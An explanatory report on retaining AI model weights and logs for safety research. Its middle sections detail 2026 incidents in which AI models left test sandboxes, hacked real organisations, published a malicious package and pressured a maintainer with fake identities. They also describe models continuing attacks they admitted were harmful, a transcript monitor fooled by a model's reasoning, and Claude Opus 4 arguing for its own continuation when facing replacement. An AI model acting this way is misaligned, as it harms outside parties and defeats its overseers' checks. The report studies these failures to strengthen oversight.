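# Should Regulators Require AI Developers to Keep Old Models and Interaction Logs for Safety Research?

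## What are checkpoints and interaction logs, and what do developers keep now?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The model can't run without them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Interaction logs are the developer's stored records of what went into the model and what it produced once people started using it. Someone who wants to find out why a model did something harmful usually needs the log, the weights or both. For now, developers mostly decide how long to keep either, within limits set by privacy law and occasional court orders.

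The difficulty is mostly timing, because a harm may be noticed only after the logs have been deleted and the model withdrawn. According to OpenAI's deprecation list, the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 stops accepting requests through the standard API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model) on 11 December 2026. Suppose that in the autumn of 2025 this model, running inside a company's health app, gave wrong dosing advice to a handful of people with a rare condition, and that a doctor spots the pattern in January 2027. Under the default terms in OpenAI's developer documentation, the logs it uses to check such apps for abuse are kept for up to 30 days. Some patients may have asked ChatGPT directly and then deleted the chat; OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives a 30-day period for deleted chats too, with some exceptions. The doctor may still find a patient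 who took a screenshot, but unless the app's maker kept its own records, nobody can count how often the advice was wrong. Nor can the doctor measure the error rate by asking the same model the same question a thousand times. OpenAI could do so only if it had kept the weights.

### From training run to shutdown

Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and some of the hardware fails along the way. Engineers save checkpoints at intervals so that they lose only hours of work in a crash, not the entire run. Most of these intermediate checkpoints have no commercial use once the run ends, but researchers might still want them. If the finished model behaves badly in some way, testing the earlier checkpoints in order shows roughly when in training the behaviour appeared. Training also produces text. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts a task many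 times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The saved attempts can reveal that the model has found a way to score well without doing the task properly, long before any customer encounters the problem.

The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test the model in invented situations and save the transcripts. These transcripts became important evidence after the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside companies' systems. They usually contain no customer data, so a company can keep them for years with little risk to anyone's privacy, but they cover only what the testers thought of trying. User conversations contain things no tester would have invented, along with people's illnesses, their employers' source code and the names of friends who never agreed to appear. A retention rule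 could sensibly treat the two kinds of record differently.

After release, one product name often covers several sets of weights. OpenAI's deprecation list includes two dated versions of GPT-4o, from 6 August and 20 November 2024, so a complaint about "GPT-4o" does not identify the weights responsible. Even the right weights may not reproduce what a user saw, because the developer's background instructions, the connected tools and the safety filters also affect the output. A log is much more useful if it records those too. Google collects a good deal of this for its Gemini chatbot. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the model's "thinking steps" and information from connected apps and devices among the data collected.

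Retirement, the end of a model's availability to users, can happen in stages. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but leave it in the API. Business customers could keep using it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. The two API versions shut down on 14 January 2027, along with the variants customers made by training them further on their own data. For most of 2026, a researcher with an API account could still experiment on a model that ChatGPT's users could no longer reach. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, while previews may get about two weeks.

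### Storing a model and running it

A company may keep a model's weights after shutting it down. According to OpenAI's list, some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, which would be impossible if the company always erased the weights on the shutdown date.

Storing weights takes disk space, while keeping a model available also takes expensive chips on standby and staff to keep the ageing model compatible with newer software. As the blogger thezvi explained in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a developer must either leave a machine idle between requests for an old model or delay each request while one starts up. Researchers can tolerate a slow start that paying customers would not accept, so a stored model can stay useful for research well after it stops making sense as a product.

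On 4 November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, committed in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and low-cost step. However, the cost and complexity of serving old models to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models.

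Anthropic gave four reasons. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when facing replacement, and the company thinks changing how it retires models could make this less likely. Some users are attached to a particular model. Researchers still have a lot to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones. Finally, models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects, a concern known as model welfare. Anthropic calls this last reason the most speculative.

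The evidence on shutdown comes from fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, sometimes by a model that did not share its values. It mainly produced arguments for its own continued existence, and it turned to misconduct when the scenario left no other option. Anthropic's announcement includes no test of whether preserving weights changes this behaviour. Of the four reasons, model welfare drew the most ridicule. Simon Willison, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, dismissed two of them as "bizarre science fiction" but was entirely in favour of archiving weights. A retention duty for safety research can likewise rest on the research argument alone, which Anthropic covered in two sentences.

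The promise leaves large gaps for researchers. It covers finished models, so Anthropic can still discard intermediate checkpoints, and it may not cover a model that the company trained and then shelved. It also doesn't cover user conversations or ordinary test transcripts, and it gives outsiders no right to use the stored weights. If Anthropic shut down, the promise would end. To address that risk, thezvi suggested that the company commit in advance to handing the weights to another custodian.

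Anthropic did add one new kind of record. When it deprecates a model, its staff ask the model structured questions about its development and use, and the company keeps the answers and its own analysis in a report. In a pilot with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers about its retirement were broadly neutral. Several people quoted by thezvi doubted that result because the same model gives quite different answers when other people question it. Anthropic concedes that context can bias the responses. An interview transcript is a poor substitute for the model itself, which a later researcher could question differently.

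Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic had released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the retirement date as 5 January 2026, but paying users of the Claude app kept access to the model after that. Others could apply to use it through the API, and Anthropic said it would grant access liberally. This lets outsiders study a retired model for safety research, though only if the developer approves them. Because the model said in its interview that it wished to go on sharing "musings and reflections", Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them. Anthropic declined to promise similar treatment for every model.

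OpenAI appears to have published nothing comparable. Its deprecation list includes dates, notice periods and recommended replacements, but not what happens to the weights. In the thread *Developer api/concern gpt-4* on the company's user forum, a user asked OpenAI to publish a clear policy on this. The best available evidence on Google, Meta and xAI is thezvi's remark in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. That is one observer's impression from a year ago, and it does not show that the others delete anything. All three have also released the weights of some models for anyone to download, and those copies will survive whatever the developer decides, but their flagship closed models have no such backup.

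### How long companies keep conversations

Developers are more forthcoming about conversations, because privacy law and customers both press them to be. For consumers, the periods appear in OpenAI's and Google's notices, in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and in a set of questions and answers that xAI (2025) wrote for users of its Grok chatbot. Business terms are in OpenAI's developer documentation, in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and in SpaceXSI's *FAQ*. (SpaceXSI is the name in xAI's current documentation; news reports from the summer of 2026 have SpaceXAI.)

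| Chatbot | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Chats flagged for safety | Business use through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days, longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days | No fixed period | Up to 30 days by default; zero retention for approved customers |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No fixed end; de-identified copies up to 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | 30 days for business accounts; no figure in the consumer notice | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 30 days; at least 30 days by default for the strongest models |
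| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay up to 3 years | 72 hours | Up to 3 years after human review | Separate terms for work accounts |
| Grok (xAI) | As long as the user keeps them | Up to 30 days, longer for safety, security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days, same exceptions | No fixed period | 30 days by default; zero retention available |

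The Grok page dates from May 2025, but the company's May 2026 privacy policy, as copied by the tracking site ConductAtlas, has the same 30-day rule for deleted chats. Meta is hard to fit into a table because its general privacy policy, also copied by ConductAtlas, sets no fixed retention period and relies on "a case-by-case determination". Under a narrower notice, Meta can keep voice transcripts from its Quest headsets for up to one year.

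These retention periods serve safety research poorly. Claude's two-year period applies to text that Anthropic's automated systems have already recognised as a violation. A failure that nobody anticipated will often go undetected, and its traces are then deleted on the ordinary schedule. Ordinary chats can be kept indefinitely, but the user may delete the one a researcher needs at any time. The collections kept longer are also unrepresentative. Anthropic keeps data for five years when a user has sent feedback, and people who press thumbs-down presumably differ from those who never noticed that the answer was wrong.

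Some records never reach the developer in readable form. Meta introduced an "incognito" mode for its WhatsApp chatbot in May 2026. *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026) reported Meta's assurance that the messages pass through an environment the company cannot access and disappear when the session ends. But MacRumors (2026) noted that lawsuits against OpenAI have involved chat logs that the plaintiffs recovered, and that there would be far less evidence without them.

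Business customers have pushed hardest for developers to keep nothing. Under zero-retention terms, a developer does not store prompts or answers, usually with narrow exceptions. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering those terms for its most capable models and began keeping their inputs and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* attributes the change to attacks that show up only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default no employee can read the stored text, and reviewers who open a flagged conversation are recorded in a log they cannot alter. In a risk report quoted in August by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and worried about losing business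 if competitors did not follow. OpenAI was then previewing a system that monitors for misuse while preserving zero retention.

Anthropic partly relented within weeks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes an arrangement in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, and automated warnings go to their staff. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use zero retention, an option that Anthropic's *Covered Models* now extends to Claude Fable 5.2, the newest generally available model. OpenAI's version also requires storage that the customer controls. If this becomes the norm, a legal duty to keep logs that binds only developers would miss many of the logs from business use, because developers would not hold them.

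Developers can also delete data all at once. In July 2026 a security researcher found that xAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, was uploading customers' entire code repositories. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, promised to delete all user data uploaded up to that point. Deletion is a good remedy for a privacy failure, but it would also destroy much of the material that an outside investigator might have used to work out what the tool had been doing. Axios also noted that customers had no clear way to verify the deletion.

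### Why biobanks are a useful comparison

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A biobank is a store of human samples, such as blood or tissue, and health data about the people they came from, which an institution keeps for research that nobody has yet planned. UK Biobank holds samples and records from about half a million volunteers. Scientists can use samples collected years ago to answer new questions or run better laboratory tests, including samples from people who were healthy then and have since fallen ill. Biobanks have had to work out how long to keep material, how to ask permission for studies that do not exist yet, and who decides which researchers get access. A store of old models and conversations would raise the same questions. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can use up a blood sample but can copy a model's weights without limit, and a stolen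 copy could do harm that a stolen blood sample could not. Biobank donors also know that they are giving blood for research, whereas most people who type a question into a chatbot are not thinking about research.

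## What did stored transcripts reveal after the 2026 AI hacking incidents?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, so its staff could check whether Claude had done anything similar unnoticed. Over the following weeks they found four incidents in which a Claude model, during a simulated hacking exercise, reached the open internet and broke into real organisations' systems. In the one that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. The investigation that followed is the fullest public test so far of what a developer can learn from old records.

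### Finding the incidents

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the first search of stored transcripts on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but some of the machines had one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The earliest incident dated from April. When Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, the two it could reach had noticed nothing.

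Anthropic's first search of the transcripts was also incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the company had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent missed a batch, which staff found in August only because they were assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6.

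Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to hacking and a large amount of text from training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents occurred in just seven test runs, so a small random sample would almost certainly have missed them.

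The wide search found all the known cases, which is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had designed it to find similar cases. If a model had falsified its results without ever touching the internet, its transcript would not have met the first scan's criteria for further review. Someone with a different question would have to search the stored transcripts again, which is possible only while Anthropic keeps them.

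The January transcript was about seven months old when someone first read it. It would have been deleted by early March under the 30-day limit that applies to most of Anthropic's business logs. Anthropic had kept it, although it had never publicly promised to do so.

### Rerunning the models

The transcripts include the reasoning Claude writes out between actions in these tests, and the July report relied heavily on it. Because Claude had regularly called its surroundings a simulation, Anthropic concluded that the models had believed this, "arguably reasonably", and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). The company was also reassured that the newest model involved, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognising a real company.

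For the September report, the researchers used the models as well as the transcripts, which allowed analyses that are impossible with transcripts alone. They could cut a transcript at any point, insert a question as if a human had interrupted the test, and see how the model answered. They could also resample, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point, often with one detail changed, and counting how often it does the same thing. Some of them examined the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, using tools that translate these into rough verbal descriptions.

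The clearest case is Mythos 5, which received a long series of tool outputs during the incident. Tool outputs are the text that comes back when a model runs a command or opens a page. The researchers showed these one at a time, without the history, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which labelled 79% of them as signs of a real system. Anthropic found only three places, about 1% of the original model's actions, where its reasoning during the incident clearly treated the outputs that way. The model treated them as part of a simulation 72% of the time and didn't consider whether the system was real in the remaining 27%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original, but that hardly explains why the original treated the outputs as simulated so often.

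The researchers also asked Mythos 5 the same question at many points in the transcript to see when the change happened. Shortly after it settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when assured that no operator would read the reply, compared with 13% without that assurance.

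The resampling experiments then tested what would have made each model stop.

| Where the rerun started | What the researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Nothing | Acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns |
| | Added stronger hints that the system was real | Still about 45% |
| | Added one line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | Never used the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% |
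| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | Added a reminder of the permitted scope just before its next step | Stopped in 90% |
| | Put the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Internal research model, where it had stopped | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| | Swapped the real company's name for a fictional one | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7, during its attack | Nothing | Acted against the real company in 69% |
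| | Added a record of a long-established business | 67% |
| | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

The results for Mythos 5 are hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If it had attacked because it sincerely believed everything was a simulation, stronger evidence that the target was real should have made it stop more often. With the hints, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued the attack just as often.

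The internal research model's decision to stop, which seemed encouraging in July, now looks mostly like luck, because the model kept attacking in nearly 95% of the ten-action reruns. It might have stopped later if those reruns had continued, but Anthropic says it doesn't know how likely that was. A transcript records only one outcome of a process that involves chance, so researchers need the model's weights, not just the transcript, to find out whether that outcome was typical.

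Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It identified the company as real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Its behaviour changed greatly when it was given evidence that it lacked permission, but not when it was given evidence that the company was real. The two models had done much the same thing but would therefore need different corrections.

Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of the incidents six weeks after its first report. It now attributes them to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after the first report, the July explanation would probably still stand.

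Anthropic lists several weaknesses in these methods. A model doesn't write down everything that influences it, and its answers to follow-up questions shift with the wording. In a rerun, it may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains its earlier misbehaviour. Other AI models graded most of the results, and staff could not check all of them by hand. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. The activation readings are the weakest evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, the readings contained a signal that the surroundings were real. However, the tool sometimes produces false information, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

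### Looking for the cause

The researchers also searched the training records for an explanation and found no single root cause. An AI grader flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes across five models. The rate did not rise as training went on, although one would expect it to if training had been rewarding this kind of reasoning.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other, partly because employees found it much more usable, but that decision looked like a mistake in hindsight. To measure the effect of such exercises, the researchers compared the released model with a version that had gone through more of them. Both had branched off from the same checkpoint partway through training. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where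 lower is better, the shared checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with more exercises 2.8. The test used only 12 scenarios. It depended on saved checkpoints that never became products, which Anthropic's public promise to preserve weights doesn't cover.

The stored transcripts were also useful for testing newer models. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 every time. But on the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. A model that continues another model's half-finished work may also behave differently than if it had done the work from the start.

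The January incident got much less attention. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but a misconfiguration kept the test running. Anthropic still had the checkpoint, since researchers asked it follow-up questions. They reported no resampling from it, and said that they had found the case late, that training had changed considerably since then, and that they preferred to focus on newer models. Keeping an old model makes it possible to study, but researchers may still decide that it isn't worth the time.

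Most of this evidence is Anthropic's account of its own failure. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the text, but they would need the model to check the reruns. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. The initial term was eight weeks from early September, with an option to extend, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported a broader arrangement in October. METR appears to have published no findings on Anthropic's incidents by early December. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

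### The British case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its own incident much sooner. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* dates the behaviour to 25–28 July. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut the tests down within about an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

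Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, were affected. Anthropic found seven affected runs in the hundreds of millions of transcripts it searched. The two rates can't be compared to judge how dangerous the model is, because most of Anthropic's transcripts came from other models or other kinds of task. AISI's setup also made trouble more likely, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits.

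Researchers can find a failure that common without an archive. AISI needed its older records to find out whether the same thing had happened before. In its August post, AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, but it gave no results.

In October the institute published its own replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a model's working record gets too long during a task, the software has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

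After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still attacked in all 25 reruns. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked when, if asked, they said that doing so would cause harm. For three of the five, this gap between answers and actions largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

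Both organisations reached nearly the same diagnosis, which AISI calls "motivated reasoning". Their agreement gives the diagnosis some support, because AISI studied a different incident and designed its own experiments. But the two teams discussed their findings during the work, so the support is weaker than two fully separate investigations would provide.

Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident at all without the model's written reasoning, so a retention rule that covered only prompts and final answers would have lost the most useful part. A log without the summaries would also have hidden some of what the model was working from. The original summary described real people as "personas", and the researchers had to reword it before they could run a fair test.

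The study also found that newer models are harder to test in this way. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but the researchers suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its transcripts and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. An older model that rarely suspects a test may be a better subject for some experiments than its successor.

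### Records that nobody reads

These findings came too late to protect the organisations whose systems Claude had entered, although Anthropic had held the evidence in its files for months. In the January transcript, the Opus 4.6 checkpoint got onto the internet by the same path that the internal research model used months later. If someone had read that transcript at the time, Anthropic could have closed the path, and at least one of the later break-ins might not have happened.

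The transcripts had been stored, but staff had no reason to search them until OpenAI's accident. They then found the first three incidents within about a day of starting, so the effort of searching hadn't been the obstacle, at least for those three. Anthropic conceded in July that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It urged other developers to search their own records. Incidents at Meta and Google have since come to light.

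Monitors that read transcripts can fail badly, and developers can use stored transcripts to find out how. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as not real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic could find this weakness only because it had kept the transcript of a real failure. AISI's experience gives some support to monitoring models live and then deleting the transcripts, since an alarm stopped the behaviour within days. But that alarm came from a general security system that happened to pick up one agent's odd traffic.

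Review and retention therefore depend on each other. A law that required only retention would achieve less than its supporters might hope, because a developer could comply in full and still learn nothing until another company's accident made the news. Regulators could also require developers to search their stored transcripts, both at regular intervals and whenever another developer reports a new kind of failure. The expense is hard to judge because Anthropic did not say what it cost to have Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. Searching test transcripts raises fewer privacy concerns than searching user conversations, for which such a requirement would be much harder to defend.

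## How many conversations must be kept to study a rare failure?

A regulator might ask developers to keep all their test transcripts. It is much less likely to ask for every user conversation, so a retention rule for those would probably cover only a sample. The right sample size depends on how rare the failure is and on whether researchers want to know only that it happens or also why.

### Finding one case and finding enough

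If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every 10,000, a developer that keeps 10,000 random conversations will have one example on average, but there is a 37% chance that it will have none. Each conversation has a 99.99% chance of being free of such advice, and 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 0.37. More generally, if a failure occurs with probability p per conversation, n random conversations contain at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This probability reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, or 30,000 conversations in this case.

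Drug-safety specialists use the same arithmetic in reverse and call it the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. A developer that searches 30,000 random conversations and finds no failures can be fairly confident that the failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000, but can't conclude that it never happens.

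A single example can teach researchers a lot if they also have the model's weights, as the Mythos 5 reruns showed, but it can't show what a class of failures has in common. For that, the number of failures matters much more than the total number of records. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, explains that 20 events in 1,000 records is a problem, while 200 in 10,000 may be fine, although the rate is 2% in both. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, showed mathematically that the precision of logistic regression estimates improves with the number of events, not with the size of the full dataset. A common rule of thumb is ten failures for each possible cause in the analysis, so a study of ten possible causes, such as the topic, language and length of the conversation, needs about 100 failures.

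The table shows roughly how many random conversations give a 95% chance of finding enough cases.

| How often the failure occurs | At least 1 case | At least 10 cases | At least 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 16,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.6 million | 12 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 160 million | 1.2 billion |

These figures assume that failures occur independently. Real failures often cluster, for example in one company's app or in the week after a faulty update. A sample can then miss a whole cluster or contain many examples of the same underlying failure.

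### Seven runs in 481 million

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how badly random sampling can work. The search found seven affected runs among about 481 million transcripts, or 1 in 69 million. If the company had kept a random 1% of transcripts, the chance that at least one of the seven survived would have been 1 − 0.99^7, or about 7%. For a 95% chance, it would have had to keep about 35% of all transcripts, or about 168 million.

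Four of the seven transcripts came from runs of the same test, in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, and the other three incidents left only one transcript each. With a 35% sample, Anthropic would probably have lost the Mythos 5 transcript, and it would have had less than a 4% chance of keeping a transcript from every one of the four incidents. To be 95% sure of keeping one from each, it would have had to keep about 98% of all transcripts.

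A much smaller archive would have been enough if Anthropic had chosen which runs to keep by type of test, because all seven affected runs came from cybersecurity exercises. Its first search covered 141,006 runs, about 0.03% of the eventual total, and included six of the seven, a failure rate of about 1 in 23,500. This is partly hindsight, but Anthropic could have made that choice without predicting the exact failure, by guessing that tests in which a model practises hacking without its usual safeguards are worth keeping.

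### Keeping more of the risky records

The same idea could work for user conversations. A developer would keep every record in certain risky groups and a small random share of the rest. The risky groups might include conversations that a safety filter flagged, sessions in which the model acts on outside systems as an agent, and conversations about high-stakes subjects such as medication.

Failures look more common in a collection like this than they are, but researchers can correct for that by weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of being kept. Suppose a developer has a million conversations and keeps all 10,000 in the risky groups and a random 1% of the rest, which is 9,900. Researchers later find 50 failures in the risky groups and three in the random sample. The 50 count once each, while the three count 100 times each because each had a one-in-100 chance of being kept. The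 estimate is therefore 350 failures, or about 1 in 2,900 conversations. Someone who ignored the weights would find 53 failures in 19,900 records and conclude that the problem was nearly eight times as common.

The correction works only if the developer stores each conversation with a record of its chance of being kept. Even then, the estimate is very uncertain, because the random share could easily have contained one failure or six instead of three, which would have changed the estimate to 150 or 650.

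Filters can also miss failures that their designers did not anticipate. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes fails to block content that it should, usually because the classifier underestimates how severe the content is. If no filter recognises a failure, records of it are kept only through random sampling. With a 1% sample, the failure has to happen about 300 times before there is a 95% chance of keeping even one record. In the earlier example of wrong dosing advice from a health app, if five patients were affected and no filter flagged their conversations, a 1% sample would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. The size of the random sample therefore limits which unexpected failures researchers can find, even if the developer keeps every flagged record.

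A broader filter might help. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. In one case, the user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and the code deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user complained. Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models. Doubling the rate helps, but a rare failure would still be rare among the filtered conversations. The filter may also miss failures that users don't notice, such as wrong dosing advice that a patient believes.

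### Why ordinary conversations are needed too

Suppose researchers collect 60 conversations containing wrong dosing advice, and 45 of them are unusually long. The model may lose track of details as a conversation goes on, or people with complicated illnesses may have longer conversations, including the ones that go well. To tell which, the researchers need ordinary conversations about medication, preferably with the same version of the model in the same weeks. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare stored blood from sick and healthy people.

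Drug studies show why zero is often the wrong baseline. The plan for *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, called for 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have suggested a risk below 1 in 417. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, so they added a comparison group to judge whether the drug was causing extra cases.

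Researchers don't need many comparison records. One per case gives roughly half the precision of an unlimited supply, four give 80%, and ten give about 91%. For 100 cases, a thousand well-chosen ordinary conversations are nearly as good as a million. A modest random share of all conversations can supply them for common subjects, though perhaps not for a rare illness.

### Failure rates in real conversations

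Developers have begun to publish rates from their own logs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving method to study 1.5 million random conversations on Claude's consumer site from one week in December 2025. It measured how often Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, making their moral judgments for them or taking over their personal decisions. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed someone's delusion of persecution. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it.

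At the first of those rates, the sample would have contained about 1,100 severe cases, which is plenty for studying patterns. A sample of 10,000 would have contained about eight. The initial filter missed about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe signs, and a developer that used such a filter to decide what to store would lose those conversations permanently.

The deletion of ordinary conversations also limited the study. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether the problem had grown over the previous year, but Anthropic keeps standard conversations for only a limited period, so they had to use more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The problem became more common in these conversations, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their troubles, or different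 people had started leaving ratings. A random sample of 100,000 conversations from each month would have removed the doubt about who left ratings. At the December rate, each sample would contain about 76 severe cases, enough to make a doubling obvious.

Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so a search for unhappy users would have missed many of these conversations.

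OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates of distress among users, which are not the same as failures by the model.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
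| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement could change these numbers significantly. When signs of psychosis or mania are this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it recognises 99% of the messages that show these signs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million messages, it would find 99 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. A rule to keep everything flagged would therefore mostly keep private messages without these signs. Expert judgement is also imperfect, as clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses in such conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

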